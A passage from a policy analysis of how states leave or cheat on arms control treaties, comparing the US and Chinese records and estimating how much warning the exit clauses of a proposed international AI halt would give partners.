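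Schmidt's results fit the part about rare exits reasonably well, since a single withdrawal harms the state that leaves, but only modestly. The result also holds when he includes only each state's first exit, so a clean record does not fully protect a state. He does not test whether each further exit does more harm.

The results fit less well with Helfer's reasoning, which relies on a state's general reputation as a cooperator. Any government can observe that reputation, yet the non-members in Schmidt's data did not react. Exit and non-ratification may also provoke reactions of different strength. On Schmidt's account, a state that never joined a treaty should face a weaker reaction than one that leaves, because it has not broken a commitment it shared with the members. States that ratified expecting it to follow might still feel let down.

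The United States may soon provide a better test of how partners react to repeated exits. In January 2026 it announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, although von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that only a handful of them are among the 90 or so formal intergovernmental organisations it belongs to. It is also due to leave UNESCO for the third time on 31 December 2026, having rejoined in 2003 and 2023. Those two returns suggest that a history of leaving does not always shut a state out, and more than half of withdrawals from international organisations end with the state returning. But an organisation loses little by readmitting a large contributor, and relying on that state to keep to an arms limit is a much bigger risk.

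No published study appears to directly compare how partners react to withdrawal, covert violation and non-ratification. One reason is that a before-and-after comparison needs a date. A withdrawal has a date, but partners learn of a covert violation at different times, as NATO's members did with Russia's 9M729 missile. Non-ratification seldom has a date, though the US Senate's 1999 vote on the test-ban treaty is an exception. A historical comparison would also miss every violation that stayed hidden.

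An experiment could avoid most of these problems by describing the same treaty to all participants, varying only whether the other state had left, cheated or never ratified, and asking whether participants would support a new agreement with that state. Each experiment so far covers only part of this question.

### How far a broken promise spreads

In late 2016, 1,098 Americans and 1,000 South Koreans took part in parallel experiments on whether a violation in one area damages trust in others. The Americans read that South Korea had promised in a security treaty with the United States not to mistreat prisoners of war. Some then read that monitors had found it violating the treaty by mistreating captured North Korean agents, and others that it had complied. Those who read about the violation rated South Korea 23.3 percentage points less likely to keep a new agreement to protect historical monuments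 in wartime than those who read that it had complied.

The South Koreans read the same story and estimated what Americans would believe. They also expected trust to fall, by 12.6 points, though differences in translation make the two figures hard to compare.

A further comparison kept the violation fixed and changed the subject of the new agreement. Americans rated South Korea's chance of keeping the monuments agreement 4.7 points higher than its chance of keeping another agreement on prisoners, and its chance of keeping an agreement on tariffs 10 points higher still. South Koreans expected the damage to spread further than it did. They thought Americans would be somewhat more trusting about monuments than about prisoners, but no more trusting about tariffs than about monuments.

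The Americans' answers support Downs and Jones's view that states have several reputations. However, people may trust any country more on tariffs than on prisoners, and the experiment could not rule this out because no group considered a tariff agreement after hearing that South Korea had complied. Participants' written explanations suggest that they mostly treated the subjects as separate. South Korea is also an American ally, and people may excuse an ally's lapse more easily.

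*International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (2024) compares reactions to allies and rivals. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a future in which either China or Japan announced a massive military build-up. Half also read that the build-up departed from that country's earlier commitment to peace. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments.

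Mentioning the broken commitment lowered China's rating by 0.40 points and Japan's by 0.16. The share of respondents who thought they would probably believe the country fell by 18 percentage points for China and by 5 for Japan, though the drop for Japan was not statistically significant. Since the build-up was the same in both versions, the same broken promise harmed China, the rival, more than Japan, the ally.

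But the reminder had no clear effect on willingness to work with either government, and China did not lose more than Japan on that or the other alternative measures. Americans seem able to distrust a country's word and still want to cooperate with it on shared problems. Rivals negotiating an arms treaty are in roughly the same position, and they sign because they hope to check each other's behaviour.

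### Denials and excuses

A state that has cheated in secret usually denies it when accused. Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, measured how much this helps. In September 2024 about 2,800 American adults read two accounts of an unnamed government accused of invading its neighbour or imprisoning its opponents. The government either declined to comment or gave one of three replies. In some versions a United Nations expert body then rebutted the reply. Participants said how strongly they supported public condemnation, expulsion from a UN body, economic penalties and aid to the victims. Morse and Pratt combined the answers into a single score.

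| Government's reply | Wish to punish, compared with no comment | Effect of a UN rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Denies the facts | Falls by 0.16 | Cancels the reduction |
| Says the rule is obsolete | No significant change | No significant change |
| Says special circumstances justified its conduct | Falls by 0.28 | Restores about 0.1 |

The denial had a small effect, a fall of 0.16, which is about a fifth of a standard deviation (a common measure of how much answers vary between people). It worked by making people less certain that the government was guilty. The appeal to special circumstances left people just as certain of the government's guilt but less outraged. The appeal mattered more than the government's record of obeying international law.

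Morse and Pratt repeated the experiment with 285 officials, mostly American, from nine countries. The results were similar, although the effect of denials was not quite statistically significant. They recruited the officials through LinkedIn messages, and only about 2 per cent of those contacted took part, so the sample may not be typical.

The experiment showed that a credible outside body can undo the effect of a denial, which is useful for cases of secret cheating. But its UN experts cited physical evidence and eyewitnesses, which are easier to find after an invasion than for a hidden laboratory. The IAEA could contradict North Korea in 1993 because its inspectors had taken samples. Nobody could similarly contradict the Soviet Union about its germ weapons in 1980, and its denials kept the question open for years.

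A state that withdraws lawfully has no violation to deny, but arms treaties require it to state the extraordinary events behind its decision. That statement resembles the appeal to special circumstances, which was the most effective reply in the experiment and still worked after the UN rebutted it. The experiment covered alleged crimes, and nobody has tested whether the result holds for lawful withdrawals. If it does, a withdrawing state may limit the reaction by giving a plausible reason.

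### Withdrawal and public opinion

Trump's first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement raised fears that other countries would follow (Kenny 2023, *Disapproval of Climate Policy Dismantlement*). In early January 2025, before the second withdrawal, Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate tested how the prospect of an exit changes public opinion. They told Americans that experts thought the United States was likely to leave the agreement, thought it was likely to stay, or were uncertain. People who expected an exit supported the agreement less, particularly Republicans (*When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, Good Authority, 2026).

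When the researchers questioned some of the same people again after Trump announced the withdrawal on 20 January, support for the agreement among Republicans was 9.3 percentage points lower. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because everyone had heard the news by then and other events could have contributed. Beliefs about climate change hardly changed.

In Argentina, people who read that their own country might leave the Paris Agreement also became less supportive of it and of international law more generally. News of the American exit slightly reduced concern about the climate but did not meaningfully change support for the agreement.

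Withdrawal seems to persuade a leader's own supporters more than it persuades foreigners. That could make it harder for a later government to rejoin, though it did not stop the United States from returning to the Paris Agreement in 2021. Arias and Bassan-Nygate measured attitudes to the agreement, the climate and international law, so their results do not show whether Argentines became less willing to rely on the United States in other treaties.

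## Reading the records of the United States and China

The United States has left three major arms control treaties since 2002, and China has left none. Both have faced unresolved accusations of secret violations. Before using either record to predict how that state would behave under an AI halt, a partner would have to ask how many demanding treaties each state had joined and how likely outsiders were to notice a violation.

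### The two records

The table covers only arms control treaties. It leaves out trade, climate and maritime cases, such as China's open rejection of the 2016 South China Sea ruling, because they are weak evidence of how a state treats limits on its weapons.

| Kind of failure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (2002), INF Treaty (2019), Open Skies Treaty (2020) | None |
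| Alleged covert violation | Russian charges over the INF Treaty (2010s), New START (2023) and the Biological Weapons Convention (2022) | American charges over the Biological Weapons Convention (since 1993) and a nuclear test in 2020 (made in 2026) |
| Signed, not ratified | SALT II (1979), test-ban treaty (1996), protocols to three nuclear-free-zone treaties (1996 and 2014), Arms Trade Treaty (2013, signature renounced in 2019) | Test-ban treaty (1996) |
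| Never joined | Bans on landmines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017) | The same three, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) |

Nuclear powers that join the nuclear-free-zone protocols promise not to threaten the zone's members with nuclear weapons. China has ratified all three of the protocols that the United States has signed but not ratified. China gave up little by doing so, because it already promises never to use nuclear weapons against states that have none.

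### American exits

On 1 January 2002 the United States was a party to five treaties that limited its forces or opened them to foreign observers: the ABM, INF, START, Open Skies and Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) treaties. It has since left three of them and suspended the CFE Treaty. START expired in 2009, and its successor, New START, expired in 2026.

Together, these treaties and New START bound the United States for about 82 treaty-years from 2002. Three exits in that time give a rate of 3.7 per cent per treaty per year. If an AI halt faced the same risk, the chance of an American exit within ten years would be about 30 per cent. This estimate is crude because it rests on only three exits, all under George W. Bush or Donald Trump. The risk under a particular president could be far higher or lower.

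All three exits took effect after the six months' notice that the treaties required. But a government can give the notice a treaty requires and still ignore its own laws. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. Congress had passed a law requiring 120 days' warning before any notice of withdrawal, but the Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting the 120 days. The law professor David Koplow pointed out in *U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, that the US Constitution sets out how the country joins a treaty but not how it leaves one. Foreign partners therefore can't count on Congress to give them extra time.

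The United States suspended the CFE Treaty on 7 December 2023, a month after Russia withdrew from it. The State Department justified the suspension by a fundamental change of circumstances, citing Russia's exit and its war in Ukraine. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this argument only under narrow conditions. The United States signed that convention in 1970 and has never ratified it, although it accepts many of its rules as customary law. China joined the convention in 1997.

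*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), a memorandum that Trump signed on 7 January 2026, contains the longest recent list of American exits. It names 66 bodies, including the UN climate convention, and 31 of them are part of the United Nations. For the UN bodies, "withdrawal" means only that the United States stops taking part or paying, as far as the law permits.

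None of the 66 restricts American weapons. The closest to arms control are the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments voluntarily report their weapons imports and exports, and a centre in Ukraine that has given former Soviet weapons scientists civilian work. The memorandum is good evidence that this government readily abandons international commitments, but weaker evidence of how it would treat a weapons limit that also bound a rival. Trump said in the memorandum that he was still reviewing further exits.

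### American findings about China

The State Department's April 2025 compliance report, which mostly covers 2024, uses "violation" when the department has determined that a state broke a binding obligation, and "concern" when the department has reason to suspect a breach but the facts or the law remain uncertain. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the report finds Russia and North Korea in violation and records a concern about China.

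The State Department believes that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. Any work before China joined the convention in 1984 would have been lawful, so the alleged violation is that China continued the programme for some years afterwards and may never have dismantled it. China has submitted the convention's voluntary declarations every year since 1989 and has never mentioned such a programme. It says it has never developed biological weapons.

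The State Department has no information showing that China destroyed the programme. That alone is a weak basis for suspicion, since Iraq could not prove in 2003 that it had destroyed its weapons either. The department is also concerned about current research at Chinese military medical institutions on toxins, including marine toxins that China's declarations leave out. Such research could serve defence, medicine or weapons.

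The accusation about nuclear testing is more specific. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said China had tried to hide its tests by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, describes this as the first direct American charge that China violated its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty.

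Decoupling could explain why the evidence is so poor. According to a 2012 study by the US National Academies, it can make an explosion in hard rock look 20 to 40 times smaller, and the rock at China's test site is hard. A 400-ton explosion would then look like one of 10 to 20 tons. The treaty's monitoring network reliably detects explosions of about 500 tons or more. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found that the signal of 22 June 2020 had features consistent with an explosion, but that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

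China calls the accusation groundless and says the United States invented it as an excuse to resume its own testing. The Chinese ambassador Shen Jian said that China had "never" violated the treaty (Associated Press, *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). China does not claim a right to small tests. Its chief negotiator told the Conference on Disarmament in March 1996 that the treaty would ban test explosions "without any threshold" (Kimball, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). The two governments therefore agree on the rule but disagree about the facts, as the United States and Russia did over the 9M729 missile.

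The timing of the charge gives some support to both sides. The United States made it more than five and a half years after the event and about three months after Trump announced new American tests. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* notes that the State Department's April 2025 report identified no new problems with China's testing and recorded only a continuing concern about its lack of openness. In the following ten months, American analysts may have reached a firmer view, or officials may have become more willing to publish a view they already held. A long delay does not show that the charge is false, since the United States also took about six years to publicly accuse Russia over its missile.

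The 2020 edition of the US State Department's compliance report said that China blocked the monitoring organisation's access to its seismic sensors, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, an analysis from the Polish research institute PISM. If this is true, it is a worrying precedent for an AI halt that relied on sensors in Chinese data centres. But the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the same edition for offering little evidence while the Trump administration was itself dismantling arms control agreements.

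Some breaches may come from companies rather than the state. In the mid-1990s, a few years after China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a Chinese state-owned company sold about 5,000 ring magnets for uranium centrifuges to an uninspected laboratory in Pakistan. The United States accepted in 1996 that it had no proof that China's leaders had approved the sale, and China promised not to help uninspected nuclear plants. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports that the United States sanctioned three Chinese entities in 2021 for supplying goods and technology that could assist missile programmes in Iran, North Korea and Syria. If a Chinese firm smuggled chips or trained a banned model during an AI halt, it would raise the same question of whether China's leaders had known.

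### Accusations against the United States

In the same report, the State Department finds that the United States complied with all its arms control obligations in 2024. A government is unlikely to publicly find itself in violation, so other countries' charges are worth examining separately.

The United States stopped counting some submarine launch tubes and bombers under New START after converting them, and Russia complained that it could not confirm the conversions were permanent. After Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, the United States withheld its own data updates, notifications and missile test data, and stopped facilitating Russian inspections. It called these steps lawful and reversible countermeasures and said it still kept to the limits on warheads and launchers, but nobody outside the American government could carry out inspections to check this.

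Russia has also accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Finke cites a 2023 report by a Russian parliamentary commission as the main statement of the charge. The laboratories belonged to an openly funded American programme that helped former Soviet states to secure dangerous germs. In November 2022 Russia asked the UN Security Council to set up an investigation. Only China joined Russia in voting for it, while three members voted against and ten abstained. The vote reflected alliances at least as much as evidence, and the charge deserves little weight.

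A more substantial criticism concerns secret American work on defences against germ weapons. In September 2001, journalists revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. The government said this was defensive research, which the Biological Weapons Convention permits. But if American intelligence had found a Chinese laboratory doing the same, the State Department would almost certainly have listed it as a concern. In July 2001, the United States had rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the convention, arguing that they would not catch cheats and would expose American commercial and defence secrets. These inspections might have helped to answer American questions about China.

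The United States has also missed a treaty deadline without trying to deceive other members. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and sends inspectors to check, required it to destroy its stockpile by April 2012 at the latest. It finished in July 2023. Other members knew throughout how much remained, because inspectors were watching the destruction.

### How much China has promised

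China has joined many arms control treaties, but few that were hard for it to keep. Only the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it ratified in 1997, subjects its own weapons-related sites to compulsory, routine inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets China keep its weapons as one of five recognised nuclear powers, and international inspectors visit only the civil sites that China offers. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the nuclear test ban treaty is not in force. No treaty limits the size of China's nuclear arsenal.

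The United States has accepted compulsory inspections or overflights under at least six treaties: INF, START, New START, CFE, Open Skies and the Chemical Weapons Convention. China had no chance to leave or break most of these, because Washington and Moscow negotiated the nuclear ones between themselves. China refused when the United States later asked it to join three-way nuclear talks. Shen called the demand "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible", because China's arsenal is much smaller than America's. That argument is fair for nuclear weapons but less relevant to AI, where the two countries are much more evenly matched.

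China has sometimes stayed out of a treaty that it did not intend to obey. It never joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and it kept testing there until 1980. The tests were bad for people living downwind, but they broke no promise. This record is mild evidence that China's government prefers staying outside a treaty to cheating within it, at least where a violation would be obvious.

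China's conduct under the chemical and biological treaties is harder to interpret. When it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, it declared former chemical weapons plants to inspectors. It has declared no past programme under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. China may be more candid when it expects inspection, or it may have had chemical weapons and no biological ones. American officials believe China had a biological programme, but they have not published enough evidence for outsiders to judge.

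### Estimating the violations nobody saw

A legal withdrawal always appears in the record, but a secret violation appears only if someone detects it. A clean record is therefore much stronger evidence that a state stays in treaties than that it complies with them.

Suppose that 20 in every 100 states are cheaters, which have a 50 per cent chance of breaking each treaty they join, and that the rest never break any. Each state has joined five treaties, and partners catch 30 per cent of violations. The chance of catching a cheater on any one treaty is then 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 per cent, and its chance of a clean record on all five is 0.85⁵, or 44 per cent. About nine of the 20 cheaters will have clean records, along with all 80 honest states. A state with a clean record therefore still has a 10 per cent chance of being a cheater.

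If partners catch 90 per cent of violations, a cheater's chance of a clean record falls to 5 per cent. Only one of the 20 cheaters would then have a clean record, so a state with a clean record would have about a 1 per cent chance of being a cheater. The number of treaties also matters.

| Share of violations caught | Chance a state with a clean record is a cheater, after one treaty | After five treaties |
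|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 18 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 12 per cent | 1.2 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 11 per cent | 0.8 per cent |

The same arithmetic works for exits if the 20 are states that tend to leave treaties, with the same probability of 0.5. Partners see every exit, so the bottom row applies. Staying in five demanding treaties would be strong evidence that a state is not a leaver, but staying in one only lowers the chance that it is a leaver from 20 per cent to 11. China has been in about one such treaty, so it is close to the second case.

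The model's inputs are invented. It also overrates the reliability of inspected states, because it assumes that a cheater is equally likely to break every treaty. But the Soviet Union cheated on the uninspected Biological Weapons Convention while it carried out the inspected INF Treaty. If cheaters behave like that, a clean record under inspection shows that the inspections worked and is only weak evidence that the state is honest elsewhere.

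Neither the United States nor China has a clean record in this sense, since both have faced accusations. Suppose a state has a 5 per cent chance of being falsely accused over each treaty it obeys. Across five treaties, with 30 per cent of violations caught, about 62 per cent of cheaters and 23 per cent of honest states would face at least one accusation. In the group of 100, that makes 12 accused cheaters and 18 accused honest states. An accusation raises the chance that a state is a cheater from 20 to 41 per cent, but the accused state is still more likely to be honest.

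Accusations differ in quality, and the two countries' violations come to light in different ways. American intelligence agencies devote enormous resources to watching China, and the State Department publishes their findings every year. China publishes nothing comparable about the United States. But American journalists, courts and members of Congress sometimes expose their own government's secrets, and nobody in China can safely do the same. It is hard to say which country's violations are more likely to be discovered.

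### What partners can conclude

The American record suggests that a president who decides a weapons treaty no longer serves the country may leave it, and will probably give the required notice. A partner should plan for this as an ordinary risk, especially after a change of government. China's record offers almost no guidance on withdrawal. China has never left an arms control treaty, but it has not yet belonged to one that forced it to give up something it badly wanted. It did suspend arms control talks with Washington in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan, which suggests that it might use its participation in a halt as leverage in other disputes.

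The American record on cheating looks good where inspectors had access. Soviet and Russian inspectors visited American missile bases for decades, and Russia had strong reason to publicise a hidden violation. Russia complained mostly about equipment it could see and how the treaties defined that equipment. There is much less evidence about uninspected American work, and the secret bomblet is a reason for caution.

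The suspicions about China mostly concern germ research and very small nuclear explosions, which are hard to verify anywhere. These suspicions are too serious for the United States to rely on China's word in a halt, but they do not show that China would cheat under strong inspection. China's behaviour under the Chemical Weapons Convention is the best available evidence of whether it would, but a single treaty is very little evidence.

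In October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to visits to each other's nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). Even a few visits would add to the evidence by showing how each government treats foreign inspectors at places it would rather keep closed, such as whether it admits them on time and lets them bring their own instruments.

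## Leaving an AI halt legally: how much warning partners would get

The United States gave the required six months' notice each time it left an arms control treaty after 2002, and a president who wanted to end an AI halt might well do the same. How well that notice protected the other members would depend on how quickly the departing state could develop dangerous AI after its withdrawal took effect, and it could probably start work immediately.

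### What a halt leaves in place

The United States needed years to build a missile defence after it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but a state leaving an AI halt might have to build almost nothing. MIRI's draft lets members keep their data centres and run existing AI models in them under inspection, so a departing state would already have working chips and the buildings and power to run them.

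A state with 100,000 H100 chips running at half their rated speed could pass the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in under six hours. Nobody knows how large a training run would be needed to build superintelligence, but the state could start trying without waiting for more hardware.

The researchers would also still be available. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. The draft would forbid much of that work, and after a few decades many of these people would have retired. In the first few years, though, a government could probably reassemble its best teams by offering them their old jobs back.

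Some provisions in the draft would slow down a state that left. The Executive Council may cap annual production of AI chips to stop members stockpiling them and then leaving. The draft controls sales of chipmaking equipment more strictly than sales of chips, because a chip is useful for only a few years while a factory can keep producing them. Scher and colleagues particularly want to prevent a country from joining, building up a chip industry as a member and then withdrawing, much as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could build civil enrichment plants before it left. Inspectors may also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so a departing state would first have to rewire its data centres. That might take weeks or months, which would help a little.

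In a post about countries outside the agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team calls members that want to leave an "outsized risk", because members would hold most of the world's AI hardware. A country that never joined would start with few chips and struggle to buy more, while the United States, if it left, would start with more computing power than any outsider.

### Article XV of the MIRI draft

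The agreement has unlimited duration, but the supreme-interests clause in Article XV lets a member withdraw because of extraordinary events. The member must give 12 months' notice to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical staff. The wording closely follows the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires only 90 days' notice.

Unlike most arms control treaties, the draft does not require the departing state to say what the extraordinary events are. Its partners would find that statement useful, since a government that leaves because foreign inspectors want to enter its military data centres presents a different problem from one that leaves because it thinks it can win a race. One more sentence in the text would add the requirement.

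The departing state's duties during the 12 months go beyond anything Scher and colleagues could readily find in earlier treaties. It must help the technical staff and the Council's members certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. In particular, it must hand over every chip cluster above the 16-H100 line, along with equipment such as advanced chipmaking machines, to Council-approved control, or permanently disable them. States usually leave a weapons treaty to regain the freedom to build the weapon, but Article XV would require a departing state to give up the means to build it before leaving.

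It is hard to see which government would comply with the clause. A government that left to build superintelligence would be giving up the chips it needed, and one that left for any other reason would end up worse off than members, which keep their chips under supervision. The clause might work on a small country under heavy pressure from the United States and China together, but probably not on either of those two.

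The draft also sets no deadlines within the 12 months. A state could keep all its chips until the eleventh month and still claim that it meant to hand them over. If it had to hand over a quarter of them every three months, partners would learn after three months whether it intended to comply, with nine months of notice left.

A state that withdraws remains subject to what the draft calls Protective Actions. If any member has credible evidence that a state is moving towards superintelligence, Article XII lets that member sabotage the state's projects, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Except in emergencies, the member must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must stop once the danger has passed.

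The legal basis for this is weak once a state has left. Members promise not to retaliate against measured Protective Actions, but a former member is no longer bound by that promise, and a treaty cannot impose duties on outsiders without their consent. The attackers would have to rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, and lawyers disagree about whether it permits a strike before an armed attack has begun.

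The commentary on the draft cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test. None of these countries had a large nuclear arsenal to retaliate with. The United States and China have such arsenals, and each can veto any Security Council resolution against itself. Scher and colleagues concede that even North Korea, a far weaker country, continued its weapons programme. The threat of Protective Actions would therefore have the most influence on the countries least able to build superintelligence.

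### Why Finke recommends four months

Finke recommends only four months' notice, in an agreement that would last five years unless members extended it. He chose that figure out of worry that a country outside the agreement might catch up while the limits held members back, rather than to give partners warning.

In Finke's scenario, China and the NATO countries have agreed to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI. An outsider that had been far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. Finke takes two building times from the research group Epoch AI. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre allows 12 months, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four. If the agreement required four months' notice, a member could give notice on the day it saw construction begin and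 be out of the agreement by the time the outsider could switch on its chips.

Four months is therefore the longest that Finke thinks members could safely wait. A shorter period would be safer for his purpose, but partners who fear each other are safer with a longer one.

He says his case holds only if members have no reliable way to predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing power, and if data centres do not become quicker to build. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, he would not include a withdrawal clause.

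Under MIRI's draft, members would instead refuse to sell outsiders chips and chipmaking equipment, and would disrupt a dangerous project if they had to. Finke's building times also fit the draft badly, because he assumes a limit close to what a single American data centre contributes to a frontier training run, and MIRI's limit is far lower. An outsider with 1,000 H100s running at half their rated speed could reach MIRI's limit in about 23 days, and could probably house the chips in an existing building.

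If an outsider threatened to overtake all the members, they could also agree to raise the limit together, without anyone leaving. A member would need to leave alone only if the members disagreed about how serious the threat was. Four months' notice seems too short for an agreement in which the United States and China fear each other more than they fear any third country.

### The exit margin

When a state leaves legally, its partners' margin is the notice period plus the state's breakout time, minus the time the partners need to respond (N + B − R). The table assumes a response time of six months.

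| Notice | Margin if breakout takes 9 months | Margin if breakout takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months (MIRI's draft) | 15 months | 10 months |
| 4 months (Finke) | 7 months | 2 months |
| None, because the state stops complying at once | 3 months | −2 months |

A state in the bottom row has openly breached the treaty, whatever it calls its departure. Partners can still respond in time if breakout takes nine months, but they will be two months late if it takes four.

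These margins hold only if partners start responding on the day they receive the notice. Governments may spend months trying to change the departing state's mind. If they did this for the first five months of a 12-month notice period, the 15-month margin would fall to 10 months. The departing state can also prepare lawfully while it waits, by recruiting staff, ordering power equipment and planning its training runs. If that cut its breakout time from nine months to four, the margin would fall further, from 10 months to five.

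How long a partner needs to respond depends on who is leaving. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and Kyle Chan told a US House committee in written testimony in April 2026 that China's top models were behind by "several months or more". Suppose either government could restart its own programme in two months. If China left, the United States, already ahead, would be ready after two months. If the United States left, China would have to restart and close the gap, which would take at least nine months. With four months' notice and a breakout time of nine months, the United States would have a margin of 11 months and China at most four. China therefore has more reason than the United States to insist on a long notice period.

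A positive margin means that partners can stop the departing state or match it in time, but the halt may still end. If that state were the United States or China, stopping it might require attacking a nuclear power, so the other country would more likely match it. Each would then have some protection against falling behind its rival, but both would be racing to build superintelligence.

### How short breakout time could be

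*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economics paper, models how breakout time shrinks during a pause. It considers two countries that stop advancing AI when one is six months ahead. If the follower then resumes while the leader stays stopped, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. It takes that long because, in the model's starting position, about 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from picking up what the leader has already worked out, and less of that remains as the gap closes. Gan modelled a follower that advances in secret, but the research would take just as long after a legal exit.

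Chips keep accumulating during the pause, and the model assumes that total computing power doubles every six months. A follower that resumes one year into the pause needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that resumes after two years needs 5.7 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, even if it resumed at the start of the pause.

On these figures, a notice period gives partners less extra time than its length. If the follower stopped complying on the first day of the pause, a partner with a response time of six months would have six months to spare. If it gave 12 months' notice that day instead, it would start work a year later but with more chips, and the partner would have 14.6 months to spare, only 8.6 months more. If the follower stopped complying without notice two years into the pause, the partner would respond slightly too late.

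Gan's inputs are illustrative, and a follower that catches up can still lose. In one run of the model, the follower overtakes a leader that stays paused for the full 36 months. The leader then restarts and still becomes the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. At the same level of AI, the follower's own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's pace. A partner with much stronger research could therefore tolerate a negative margin, as long as a temporary lead did not let its rival do something irreversible.

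AI systems that help with AI research could shorten breakout time much further. Gan's model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning to when it surpasses human scientists. At full speed this takes 18 months, with about 15 months for the first half of the progress and only about three for the second, because better AI makes the research faster. If a halt froze AI at the halfway point, a state that left and resumed at full speed would need roughly three months to finish. If its partners needed six months to respond, they would have nine months to spare after a 12-month notice and one month after a four-month notice, but would be three months late without notice.

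Scher and colleagues wanted governments to stop before AI could do much of the work of creating superintelligence. As of August 2025, it was not obvious to them that existing models could substantially advance that work. They warned that once models could, a halt would have to control what people used them for as well as how they trained new ones. Models have become much stronger since then, so a state that left a halt agreed today would have less work left to do than if the halt had been agreed in August 2025.

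The most extreme figures concern Plan A, in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that the United States and China slow AI down while continuing to build data centres. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026), a post from the research organisation Forethought, calculates that computing power would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an uncontrolled burst of AI-driven progress about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the burst would run about 25 times faster than one in 2030, and progress that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. A state that broke away could also switch at once to powerful new algorithms that companies held but the rules had kept them from using.

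If breakout took half a month and the response six months, partners would need at least five and a half months' notice. That is longer than the four months Finke thinks members could safely wait, so no notice period would meet both needs. MIRI's draft should make this conflict less severe, because it bans much of the research and lets the Council limit chip production. But the Council doesn't have to limit chip production, and if it never did, breakout time would probably shrink every year.

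### How one notice leads to others

Scher and colleagues worry that if one country left to race for superintelligence, "others might follow". In the MIRI Technical Governance Team's account, other countries would probably try to sabotage that country's project, but those with their own hardware might abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubted that sabotage would work.

When one member gives notice, the notice period gives the others a reason to give theirs quickly. If the United States gave 12 months' notice on 1 January and China did the same on 1 February, China would be free to leave only a month after the United States. If China waited until 1 July to see whether the United States was serious, it would be free six months after. International law normally lets a state revoke its notice before it takes effect, so a state can give notice early as a precaution and still change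 its mind. Other members cannot easily tell a precautionary notice from a serious one, and each new notice makes the next more likely.

Whether the chain stops depends on how many departures each member would tolerate. In a group of five countries with large stocks of chips, the first might leave whatever the others do, the second if one other has left, the third if two have, the fourth if three have and the fifth if four have. All five would then leave. If the second country instead waited for two departures, only the first would leave. Credible plans to contain the first country could therefore save the agreement even if that country never returned.

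Article XV would work worst if one withdrawal led to others. If the United States and China had both given notice, each would have to place its chips under controls that both had approved while watching the other prepare to race, so neither would want to go first.

*five counterintuitive insights from plan a* (2026), a post by one of Plan A's co-authors, reports a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. The author puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the deal at around 20 per cent and considers breakdown the larger danger. America's exits from arms control treaties since 2002 suggest that the United States has about a 30 per cent chance of leaving a given treaty within ten years. If China were equally likely to leave, and the two decided independently, the chance that at least one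 would leave would be 51 per cent. This is close to the colleague's estimate partly by luck, since the 50 per cent also covers a deal that decays without anyone leaving, and China has no record of exits to measure.

### Threatening to leave

A member can lawfully use the exit clause to bargain, as the United States did with the Universal Postal Union. A member of the halt could give notice and then offer to stay if the others raised the training limit or exempted its military data centres. It could also ask for something unrelated, such as an end to American weapons sales to Taiwan.

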